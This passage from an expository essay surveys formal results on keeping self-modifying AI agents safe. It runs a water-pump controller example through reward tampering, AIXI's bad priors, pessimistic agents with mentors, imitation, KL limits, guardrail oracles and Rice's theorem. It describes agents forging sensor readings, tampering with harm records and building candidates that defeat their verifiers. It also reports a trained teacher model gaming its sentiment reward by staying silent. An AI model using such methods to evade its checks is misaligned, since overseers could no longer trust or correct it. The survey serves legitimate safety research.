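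A designer can try to remove the incentive to tamper. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish changing the reward function from changing the information it receives, and propose design principles against each. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends calculating utility from the agent's model of its environment. The controller would then score its best estimate of the water level, and forging a reading would not raise that estimate.

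This method requires an accurate model. The same paper replies that an agent with an inaccurate model can fail in simpler ways, such as shooting itself with a pistol it mistakes for a hair dryer. That is a fair reply to people who prefer reward signals, but it doesn't make an accurate model easier to build.

### Averaging over a catastrophe

Now suppose that nobody can tamper with the score and the agent's probabilities are correct. The fallback yields 0.50 for certain. A rewrite yields 0.60 with probability 0.9 and otherwise causes a catastrophe that scores 0. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, so the verifier accepts it. If these are the only two options, the rewrite is also optimal. A limit of 1 per cent on the probability of catastrophe would rule it out.

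The verifier would accept even greater risks. A rewrite that yields *g* when it works passes as long as the probability of catastrophe is at most 1 − 0.50/*g*. The risk the agent accepts therefore rises with the possible gain, from about 17 per cent for a rewrite that yields 0.60 to 50 per cent for one that fills the tank.

A positive expected gain may justify the risk for someone who runs a thousand pumps and can tolerate losing about a hundred of them. But a designer with only one pump gets either 0.60 or the catastrophe, never the average. The score of 0 also treats the catastrophe as no worse than an empty tank, as it did with Bold's floods. The expected utility would fall below 0.50 only if the catastrophe scored less than −0.40.

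### Optimal only in the long run

An agent that doesn't know its environment can't act optimally from the start, so a common requirement is that it eventually does. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward converges with probability 1 to the best still achievable. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between the two, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

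The gap measures only how far the controller falls short of the value still achievable. Suppose the controller permanently wrecks the pump on day 3. It is now in a trap, a state from which it can never recover the value it has lost. Every policy earns 0 from then on, so the gap is zero and the controller counts as optimal.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that asymptotic optimality pushes agents towards being destroyed or incapacitated. Their main theorem assumes that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and that its true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings nearly maximal rewards forever. Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

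An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to cause it. More precisely, some computable plan with a fixed number of steps must have at least a fixed probability ε of causing the event at each of these opportunities. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer gets such opportunities.

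The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting opportunities to try a plan, such as running Surge for a day, but tries it only five times.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one, except that a sixth try would bring maximal rewards forever.
3. The agent never makes the sixth try, so it behaves the same way in both environments.
4. In the second environment it could always have earned the maximum, but it never comes close. The gap therefore doesn't shrink to zero, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal.
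5. The agent must therefore try every such plan infinitely often. If each try destroys it with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − ε)^*n*, which approaches zero.

If each use of Surge has a 1 per cent chance of wrecking the pump, the chance that it has been wrecked is about 63 per cent after 100 uses and more than 99 per cent after 500. A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but it requires the opportunities to make up a positive fraction of all time steps. Cohen and colleagues also simulated three asymptotically optimal agents on a grid of 100 squares, some containing traps, and the agents explored until they fell into the traps.

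The theorem doesn't limit how long the destruction can take, so an agent might work well for a very long time before it destroys itself. Being "incapacitated" can also be a good result. If engineers fit a valve so that no program can split the pipe, the pump's destruction becomes inaccessible and the workshop loses nothing. Cohen and colleagues accept this for simple cases such as a chess program, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

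Many results in reinforcement learning avoid the problem of permanent mistakes by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents arrange a child's surroundings, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. The assumption may be reasonable for a pump on a test bench, but it excludes the cases that matter for safety.

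The theorem doesn't cover AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In one example, the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 at each step or try a second action. It assigns probability ½ to the second action never giving a reward, and ½ to it giving nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth at least 0.5875 per step on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again.

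Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when exploration is dangerous. Their own proposal is to leave exploration to a trusted mentor.

### Dependence on the prior

An agent that stops exploring may never correct the beliefs that made it stop. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that this can happen to AIXI. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. They construct languages in which the prior makes AIXI behave almost arbitrarily badly.

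Their "dogmatic prior" can hold AIXI to any computable policy that earns more than some small amount ε. Take a policy that fills the tank to only 5 per cent each day, and let ε be 0.01. The construction is as follows:

1. Start with an ordinary universal prior. Add an environment that looks exactly the same as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation.
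2. Give this punishing environment 100 times as much weight as the ordinary prior. Their probabilities are then about 0.99 and 0.01.
3. Following the policy is worth 0.05 in either case.
4. Deviating is worth nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most about 0.01.
5. AIXI therefore follows the policy. Both hypotheses predict the same observations along the way, so their probabilities never change.

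AIXI leaves the tank nearly empty every day, and this is optimal under its own prior. Leike and Hutter show that for any ordinary universal prior, there is another that makes AIXI score almost as badly as possible when measured by the ordinary one. They also show that any computable policy, including "do nothing", is almost optimal under some prior. And if the agent has a finite lifetime, there is a prior under which all policies are equally good, because the rewards don't depend on what the agent does.

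The choice of prior matters much less for prediction than for action. A predictor sees the next item in a sequence whatever it guessed, so a prior based on a badly chosen language adds only a limited number of errors. An agent sees the consequences only of the actions it takes, so it can miss the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

Leike and Hutter agree that these languages are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that ordinary programs remain short in the new language isn't enough, because the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 makes them only 7 bits longer. These are worst cases, and a designer who picked a standard programming language would probably not end up with such a prior by accident. But the proof that AIXI is optimal doesn't rule out such a prior, because the proof holds for bad priors too.

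Pareto optimality doesn't depend on a prior, but it is too weak to guarantee safety. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. But Leike and Hutter prove that if the class of environments includes all computable ones, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that floods the workshop every morning. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, there is a first point at which the rival's different choice leads to that advantage. Some computable environment leads both policies to this point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the given policy's choice and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

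Leike and Hutter consider weak asymptotic optimality the only achievable and nontrivial notion of optimality among those they review. A designer who wants an optimality guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior therefore has to accept the exploration that can destroy the agent.

### Writing safety into the utility function

A defender of optimality proofs can reply that the designer should choose a utility function that gives enough weight to safety, and Schmidhuber's theorem allows this choice.

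For the pump, the designer could score a flood as 0, an empty but dry tank as 0.98, a half-full tank as 0.99 and a full tank as 1. The installed program scores 0.99. A program with flood probability *p* has an expected utility of at most 1 − *p*, so no program with a flood probability above 0.01 can pass. The table below compares this score with the original for three rewrites. Each fills the tank to 60 per cent unless it causes a flood, which leaves the tank empty.

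| Flood probability | Original expected utility (must reach 0.50) | New expected utility (must reach 0.990) | Within the 1 per cent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.540, accepted | 0.893, rejected | no |
| 0.5 per cent | 0.597, accepted | 0.987, rejected | yes |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.599, accepted | 0.991, accepted | yes |

Under the new score, the agent rejects the dangerous rewrite, but it also rejects one that satisfies the limit. A score that counted only floods would express the limit exactly but would give the agent no reason to fill the tank. No single expected score can require both that a rewrite does not lower the expected water level and that it keeps the flood probability below 1 per cent.

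Two papers give more general results about what a score can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that some tasks cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on the current situation, not on earlier history. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out the conditions under which a goal is equivalent to maximizing expected total reward. A designer would have to check that the safety requirement satisfies these conditions.

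The designer could also score each rewrite by its worst possible outcome. The rewrite with an expected utility of 0.54 would then score 0 and be rejected in favor of a fallback that always yields 0.50. Cohen and colleagues list a related method, maximizing the lowest expected reward over a set of plausible models. This makes the agent less dependent on its prior, because the models' probabilities don't affect the result. If one model in the set includes a weak pipe, Surge scores only 0.05, however unlikely that model is.

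But the result depends on which outcomes and models the designer includes. If the pump's computer can fail and leave the tank empty, every program has a worst outcome of 0. A verifier that only requires a program to be at least as good as the fallback would then accept every program, while one that requires a strict improvement would accept none. The same happens if the designer includes every computable environment, since one of them gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does. The designer therefore has to exclude some possibilities as too remote, and the proof offers no protection if one of them occurs.

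The designer also has to define the harm. If "flood" means a signal from a moisture sensor, disconnecting the sensor can be optimal. If it means water on the workshop floor, the agent's model has to predict correctly which actions put water there. The designer must also set an acceptable level of risk and decide whether that limit applies to each rewrite or to all of them together. After that, it seems simpler to put the limit directly into the target theorem, like the clause that blocked Bold, than to build it into a score.

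## Agents with proven limits on the harm they cause

The target theorem can include a limit on flooding only if the designer can define a flood and supply a model that predicts it. Since 2019, researchers have also proved limits on harms that nobody defined in advance. Their agents rely on a trusted person, a set of hypotheses that includes the truth, or both.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

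Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that keeps a weighted set of world-models, as AIXI does, but judges each policy by the worst result it considers plausible. It also has a mentor, a trusted adviser who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until their weights add up to more than β, a number slightly below 1.
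2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. This is the policy's pessimistic value, and the agent selects the policy for which it is highest.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
4. If the mentor's result beats the best pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the best pessimistic value is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

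Suppose the pump's agent has three world-models. In Sturdy, the inlet pipe withstands any pressure. In Fragile, it splits under Surge. In Jinxed, loading any new program ends all rewards forever. The table gives the expected reward per day.

| Program | Sturdy (weight 0.90) | Fragile (0.07) | Jinxed (0.03) | Average | Worst case, β = 0.95 | Worst case, β = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
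| Early | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Surge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the average will load Surge. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only Sturdy and Fragile, so it loads Early. With β at 0.98, it must also consider Jinxed, and it keeps the installed program.

Jinxed looks absurd, but the safety theorem depends on models of this kind. Take any event that has not yet happened, such as a flood. The theorem states that, with probability at least

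1 − (1 − β)/(*c* · *w*),

the agent never causes this event for the first time, though the mentor still might. Here *w* is the prior weight of the true world-model, and *c* is the weight of a second model relative to the true one. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. The second model copies the true one until the event happens, and then predicts a reward of 0 forever.
2. Until the event happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at *c*.
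3. The true model can lose weight through misleading observations, but the chance that its weight ever falls to *w*/*k* is at most 1/*k*.
4. If β is close enough to 1, the second model therefore probably stays in the set that the agent considers.
5. Any action that causes the event then has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent chooses something better, and if nothing better exists, the mentor decides.

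The designer doesn't have to describe the event, because the theorem covers floods, burst pipes and events nobody has thought of, provided that a program of limited complexity could recognize them from the agent's history. But the true world-model must belong to the agent's set, and β may have to be extremely high. If *w* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.01, limiting the risk to 1 per cent requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which should raise *w*, the true model's weight. If *w* reaches 0.5, a β of 0.99995 is enough. But the designer doesn't know *w* or *c*, and *c* is smaller for events that take a longer program to describe.

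The agent also can't tell harmful novelties from harmless ones, so a high β stops it from loading Early. If the mentor loads Early one morning and the rewards continue, this refutes Jinxed, and the agent can load Early from then on. That may take a while, because the agent rarely hands over the decision. If the random amount in step 4 is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 2, the agent does so on only about 2.4 per cent of mornings, even if it is certain that the mentor would load Early every day.

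After the first flood, the theorem no longer covers the event "a flood". It still covers "a second flood", but that event has a slightly longer description, so *c* is smaller and the guarantee is weaker.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. In one example, the agent outperforms a mentor who tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, because it learns to take the larger reward more than half the time. The agent only has to match its mentor, so the theorem that asymptotic optimality drives agents towards destruction doesn't apply to it. But the performance results set no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and the agent is tractable only with very simple sets of models.

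Pessimism may also discourage tampering with rewards. If one plausible model bases the reward on the water in the tank, a pessimistic agent assigns a low value to jamming the gauge, even if another model bases the reward on the gauge. Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal argument and warn against relying on it.

The theorem extends to some kinds of self-modification. If the controller can free memory by deleting the file that contains its own program, the theorem applies to the file's disappearance as it does to any other event. AIXI might delete the file, but a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering a model in which deletion ends its rewards, so it leaves the file alone. For the same reason, it may refuse every useful rewrite until the mentor has made a similar one. The proof assumes that the agent keeps following its pessimistic policy. If a hardware fault, an intruder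 or a rewrite chosen by the mentor changes that policy, the bound no longer applies.

### Avoiding traps with an adviser's help

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why no algorithm can guarantee good results in every environment with traps. In an example similar to the paper's, a pump has two unmarked levers. One fills the tank and the other wrecks the pump permanently, but in a second workshop the levers are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which workshop it is in can't find out by experiment without risking the pump. Kosoy's solution is to let the agent delegate individual actions to an adviser.

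The adviser must be "ε-sane". This means that the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. The adviser may therefore be a mediocre operator, as long as their mistakes are never fatal. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with N equally probable hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's habits.
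2. At the start of each interval of T steps, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and plans to follow a policy that is optimal under it.
3. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. If so, it takes the action. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis that falls below a threshold η.

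An action that a sane adviser might take can't lead into a trap, so every action that passes the check is safe as long as the algorithm keeps the true hypothesis. The main danger is that misleading observations cause the algorithm to discard that hypothesis.

Kosoy's theorem limits regret, the difference between the expected utility of the best policy for the environment and that of the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of γ,

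regret < C · Ξ · (1 − γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (*m* + 1))^(1/4).

C is a constant, A is the number of actions, and *m* measures how damaging a non-fatal mistake can be. The bound also limits fatal mistakes. If wrecking the pump at the start would lose half of the possible utility, an agent with a regret of 0.01 does so with a probability of at most 0.02.

This bound shrinks slowly as the agent's planning horizon grows, where the horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Dividing the bound by 10 takes a horizon 10,000 times as long. The number of delegations grows only about tenfold over the same range. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and three actions, ε is 0.1, a non-fatal mistake can lose up to nine full tanks, and C is 1. The bound then falls below 1, the highest possible regret, only when the horizon exceeds about 300 million steps, or 800,000 years of daily decisions. The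 algorithm may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Kosoy's analysis also requires finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must set η and T in advance for a particular horizon. The adviser must be sane in every state, including strange ones the agent's own actions bring about.

The agent's algorithm never changes in this model. A designer could represent the loss of the agent's program as a state in which the pump ignores all further commands. That state is a trap, so a sane adviser would avoid it, and so would the agent. This protects the agent from losing its program in the ways the hypotheses describe, but it doesn't give the agent a way to approve a successor.

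### Imitating a trusted person

An agent that only imitates a safe person needs to know what that person would do, but it doesn't need a model of the world. Early mistakes can take it into situations the person would never have reached. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the pessimistic method to models of the person, whom they call the demonstrator. Their imitator learns while it acts, in an environment that never restarts.

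The imitator keeps every demonstrator model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all more probable ones. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

| Program | First model | Second model | Imitator's own choice |
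|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Early | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Surge | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

In this example, the imitator asks with probability 0.20. It never loads Surge on its own initiative because one plausible model gives Surge a probability of 0.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true demonstrator model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is its prior weight. The expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is finite, so requests for help become rarer over time. They also simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. With about half a million demonstrator models, the imitator asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps, or on roughly 4 per cent of the steps on which a client wanted a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

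The main safety theorem covers any event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator always acted. It gives an upper bound on the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the set. This bound approaches zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does, but extremely slowly. With three actions, *w* = 0.01, α = 0.001 and a period of 100 steps, the bound falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than 1 divided by a number with more than 100,000 digits.

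We can calculate a more useful bound for short periods. While the true model is in the set, the imitator's own probability for an action never exceeds the demonstrator's. Requests for help add at most the probability of asking times the demonstrator's probability for that action. If the probability of asking never exceeds 0.20, any sequence of events over ten days is at most 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as likely as under the demonstrator. A flood with a probability of 0.001 under the demonstrator would then have a probability of at most about 0.006 under the imitator.

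The demonstrator's true policy must be among the imitator's models, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. The comparison with the demonstrator also requires that an action have the same effect whoever chooses it, a condition they call fairness. Self-modification can break this condition. For example, a human operator who runs the pump by hand may sensibly delete the controller's program file to free memory, but an imitator that copies this action deletes its own program and cannot run the next day.

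### Staying close to an imitator

We can't expect an imitator to do much better than the person it copies. Developers of language models therefore commonly start with a base model that predicts human text and train it further with rewards, while limiting how far its behaviour can move from the base model. They measure this distance as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is roughly how much evidence, on average, the new model's actions would give an observer that they didn't come from the base model.

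*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit can fail if the base model is an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages its hypotheses instead of taking the minimum. If the two demonstrator models in the table are equally probable, the imitator loads Surge with probability 0.025. Suppose the first model is correct, so the demonstrator would never load Surge. A policy that is certain to load it diverges infinitely from the demonstrator but by only log₂(1/0.025) ≈ 5.3 bits from the imitator, so a limit of 10 bits allows the policy.

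Their main theorem extends this to a whole lifetime of actions:

1. For every hypothesis about the demonstrator, another behaves identically until some unprecedented event and maximizes reward from then on.
2. If the event and the reward are simple, the second hypothesis takes only a few more bits to write down. With 20 extra bits, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight.
3. Observations before the event can't distinguish the two, so more training data doesn't reduce this fraction.
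4. After the event, the agent can therefore pursue almost the maximum reward for a one-off cost of about 20 bits.

More data makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. If near-maximal reward requires seizing the reward signal, a modest KL limit might not stop the agent from doing so.

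One experiment tested part of the argument by training a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher and rewarding it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Switching to silence early in the conversation used up much of the teacher's KL allowance, but staying silent used little more. Another language model preferred the original teacher to the one with the larger allowance in 89 per cent of comparisons. The experiment produced bad teaching rather than a catastrophe, and it didn't test the claim that reward-maximizing policies are generally simple.

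Replacing the averaging imitator with the pessimistic one solves the problem in theory. The pessimistic imitator's probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's while the true model remains in its set, so a policy close to the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. Surge would have a probability of 0, so no finite KL limit would allow it. But the agent must sometimes ask for help, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator at scale. Self-modification is also dangerous here, because the limit applies to a successor only if someone continues to enforce it.

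### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general framework for proving that a system is safe. It resembles the trusted checker around an untrusted proposer, but the theorem to be proved is about harm instead of expected utility. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then establishes that the system satisfies the specification in that model, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The verifier may also provide an estimate of that limit, as long as the estimate converges on the right value as computing time grows.

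They argue that testing isn't enough for highly capable systems. A million safe miles are evidence of a driverless car's safety only as long as conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Someone could also have planted a trigger in a model so well hidden that no feasible test would find it. As a precedent for relying on theory, they mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers understood bridges better.

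An obvious objection is that the specification is hard to write. "The workshop floor stays dry" is fairly easy to formalize, but "the system never causes anyone harm" requires definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to define in general. They suggest defining harm separately for each context, or using several specifications at once, possibly learned from data. This would reduce the damage from any one bad definition, although all of them could omit the same harm.

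The world model is probably the harder part. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. For the pump, a cautious model could allow for any pipe strength within a wide range. The designer still has to think of weak pipes, which is also the drawback of requiring a proof under several models.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a research programme, not a finished system. Yoshua Bengio, one of its contributors, also worked on a possible verifier, in a paper that still calls it an open question whether and how the programme can succeed.

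### A guardrail based on the most cautious theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a committee. Each member has a different theory of the world, all the theories fit the data, and one of them is correct. A majority vote could overrule the member who is right. But if the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, it can't underestimate the risk.

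The proposed guardrail, or Bayesian oracle, considers a set of plausible theories, chosen by the same rule the pessimistic imitator uses. It rejects an action if any of these theories gives a probability of harm above a chosen threshold. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm for any action.

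Suppose later observations have given Sturdy a weight of 0.995 and Fragile 0.005. Surge floods the workshop with probability 0.001 under Sturdy and 0.95 under Fragile. The weighted average probability is about 0.006, so a guardrail that used this average would approve Surge under a limit of 1 per cent. With α at 0.001, the oracle still includes Fragile in its assessment and rejects Surge. If Fragile is true and started with a weight of 0.07, the guarantee holds with a probability of about 98.5 per cent.

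Taking the maximum also prevents strategic hypotheses from getting a dangerous action approved while the true theory remains in the set, though they could still make the oracle reject harmless actions.

This protection blocks many useful actions. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that exploded when a payout was too high. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With a large α, it often underestimated the danger of the riskiest actions. With values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. As with Bold's floods, the risk adds up over many actions. A limit of 10 per cent per action permits a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions.

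The designer doesn't have to write a definition of harm, but the oracle needs data about it, and an agent could tamper with the records. The theories "harm has occurred" and "someone has recorded harm" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate, so both stay in the set if α is small enough. If tampering is harm under the first theory, the oracle can veto the first attempt to tamper.

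In practice, a neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to keep the agent from learning to exploit the network's errors. The hostile proposer raises the same problem, but in that case the checker follows fixed rules that someone can verify.

The oracle evaluates a self-modifying agent's rewrites of itself as it does any other action. Because of the Vingean principle, it usually can't evaluate a smarter successor in a single check. A designer could instead leave the oracle in place and have it check each of the successor's actions separately. The successor could then be any program, as long as it can't alter the oracle, corrupt the oracle's data or send commands to the pump without the oracle's approval.

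## What no automatic gate can decide

Every gate described so far rejects some good changes, as the pump's checker did with Opaque. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no automatic gate can accept every good change and no bad ones for all possible programs.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which critics cite against Gödel machines, rules out any procedure that decides for every program whether what it computes has a property that some programs have and others lack. The theorem follows from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can decide for every calculation whether it will ever finish. A gate that could always determine whether a pump program will ever send the command "full speed" would contradict Turing's proof. For any calculation, we could write a pump program that carries out the calculation first and sends the command only if the calculation finishes. The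 gate's verdict on that program would then show whether the calculation finishes.

By contrast, a gate can easily check properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines or contains the command "full speed". If programs can send only the commands written in their text, a gate that rejects every program containing "full speed" will never accept one that sends it. However, the gate will also reject programs that contain the command but would never send it.

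No general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary modification to a program is an improvement, because that depends on what the modified program does. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Wiedermann with pointing this out in 2012.

### A candidate that reads the verdict

Moser and colleagues turn this into a theorem about gates. They use a deliberately simple score: a program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The gate receives the code of the current program and of a candidate, and it must always reach a verdict. Their Theorem 1 states that no such gate is both sound and complete. The proof goes as follows:

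1. Suppose that a sound and complete gate exists. Let the current program be one that stops and outputs 0, so it scores 0.
2. Write a candidate that runs the gate on the current program and the candidate's own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible.
3. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1. The gate always reaches a verdict, so the candidate always stops.
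4. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement. The gate is therefore not sound.
5. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate scores 1 and is an improvement. The gate is therefore not complete.

A pump program of this kind would leave the pump off if the gate accepted it and fill the tank if the gate rejected it. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another.

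Theorem 2 also rules out a search procedure that doesn't judge every candidate but returns one improvement from the proposer's list whenever the list contains any. This holds even if the procedure can read the proposer's code. The proposer can put a candidate at the top of its list that is bad if the procedure picks it and good otherwise, then fill the rest of the list with copies of the current program. If the procedure picks the first candidate, it has picked a bad one. If it doesn't, the list contained an improvement and the procedure missed it, returning either nothing or a copy of the current program.

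Tossing coins doesn't help either. Suppose a gate uses ten coin tosses and, for every pair of programs, gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3. A program without coin tosses could run the gate on all 1,024 possible sequences of tosses and adopt the majority verdict. It would always be right, which contradicts Theorem 1. The same argument works for any number of tosses, provided the gate always stops.

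Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to construct a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists, so the guarantee is still false. A proposer may also learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts. If the gate stores earlier proposals, each state of its memory still has a candidate that defeats it, though the candidate differs from state to state.

Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't constrain a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't a computable procedure. This seems a weak reason to rely on people. If a program could predict the person's verdicts, a candidate could exploit those predictions in the same way. The theorems also give no reason to think the person would judge correctly.

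### Bounded tests and a falling score

The candidate in Theorem 1 needs enough time to run the gate. Theorem 3 prevents this by limiting the number of proposals, the time to produce each one and the time the gate runs each one. The gate can then test every proposal. With 100 proposals, one minute to produce each and one minute to run each, the search takes at most 201 minutes, including one minute to run the current program. It finds an improvement, now defined as a better score within the time limit, if there is one. A candidate that tried to run this whole search during its own one-minute test would run out of time and score 0.

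The result also holds for agents that interact with an environment, if the numbers of steps, actions and observations are finite and all probabilities and rewards are computable fractions. The calculation may still take far too long. For example, a pump with three possible gauge readings a day has about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible histories over 30 days.

The guarantee covers only the bounded score, and Proposition 2 shows how much harm this can allow over several rounds. Suppose the pump's controller has six diagnostic tasks, such as finding a leak or a stuck valve, and the gate allows one minute for each. The first program solves all six but takes slightly more than a minute on each. Each update makes the controller fast at one task and unable to do another.

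| Program | Solved within a minute (bounded score) | Solved later | Never solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After round 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

By its own measure, the gate is right to accept all three updates, but they leave the controller able to solve only half of the tasks. This happens without any candidate reading the verdict, and the proposer need not be hostile. If a diagnosis were useless after a minute, the bounded score would be the right one and the updates would be real improvements. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss if the limit were long enough. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these checks.

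The paper uses classical mathematical tools and describes Theorem 1 as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. It claims as new the explicit candidate that exploits the gate, the result about searching, and the account of which limits restore the guarantees and where those guarantees stop. The paper also formalizes Theorems 1 to 3 in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. This makes a mistake in those three proofs very unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the definitions fit real agents. The formalization doesn't cover the results about coin tosses and falling scores.

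### Giving up completeness

Theorem 1 rules out only gates that are both sound and complete. A gate that accepts a change only if it comes with a valid proof always reaches a decision, and it is sound if its theory is sound.

Such a gate misses infinitely many improvements. A program could work through all possible proofs in order and list every pair of programs that the gate might accept. But no program can list all the true improvements and nothing else, because in some of them the current program scores 0 only by running forever, and no amount of running it can confirm that. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a program could add them to the list of pairs the gate might accept and so list exactly the true improvements, which is impossible.

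Missing some improvements may be acceptable, since they need not include the ones a designer wants. Schmidhuber replied similarly to critics who cited Rice's theorem. The designer can also write programs with a proof in mind, for example by passing every command through a short routine that removes "full speed". Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one such program, because it concerns procedures that must handle every program.

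This distinction is often missing from arguments that advanced AI is impossible to control. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses the halting problem to argue that containment would be incomputable even if we could write down a perfectly reliable set of control strategies. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is also pessimistic about containment, notes that this proof works "only for arbitrary programs". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* makes the same point with an analogy. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle, because the programs they actually carry out aren't arbitrary.

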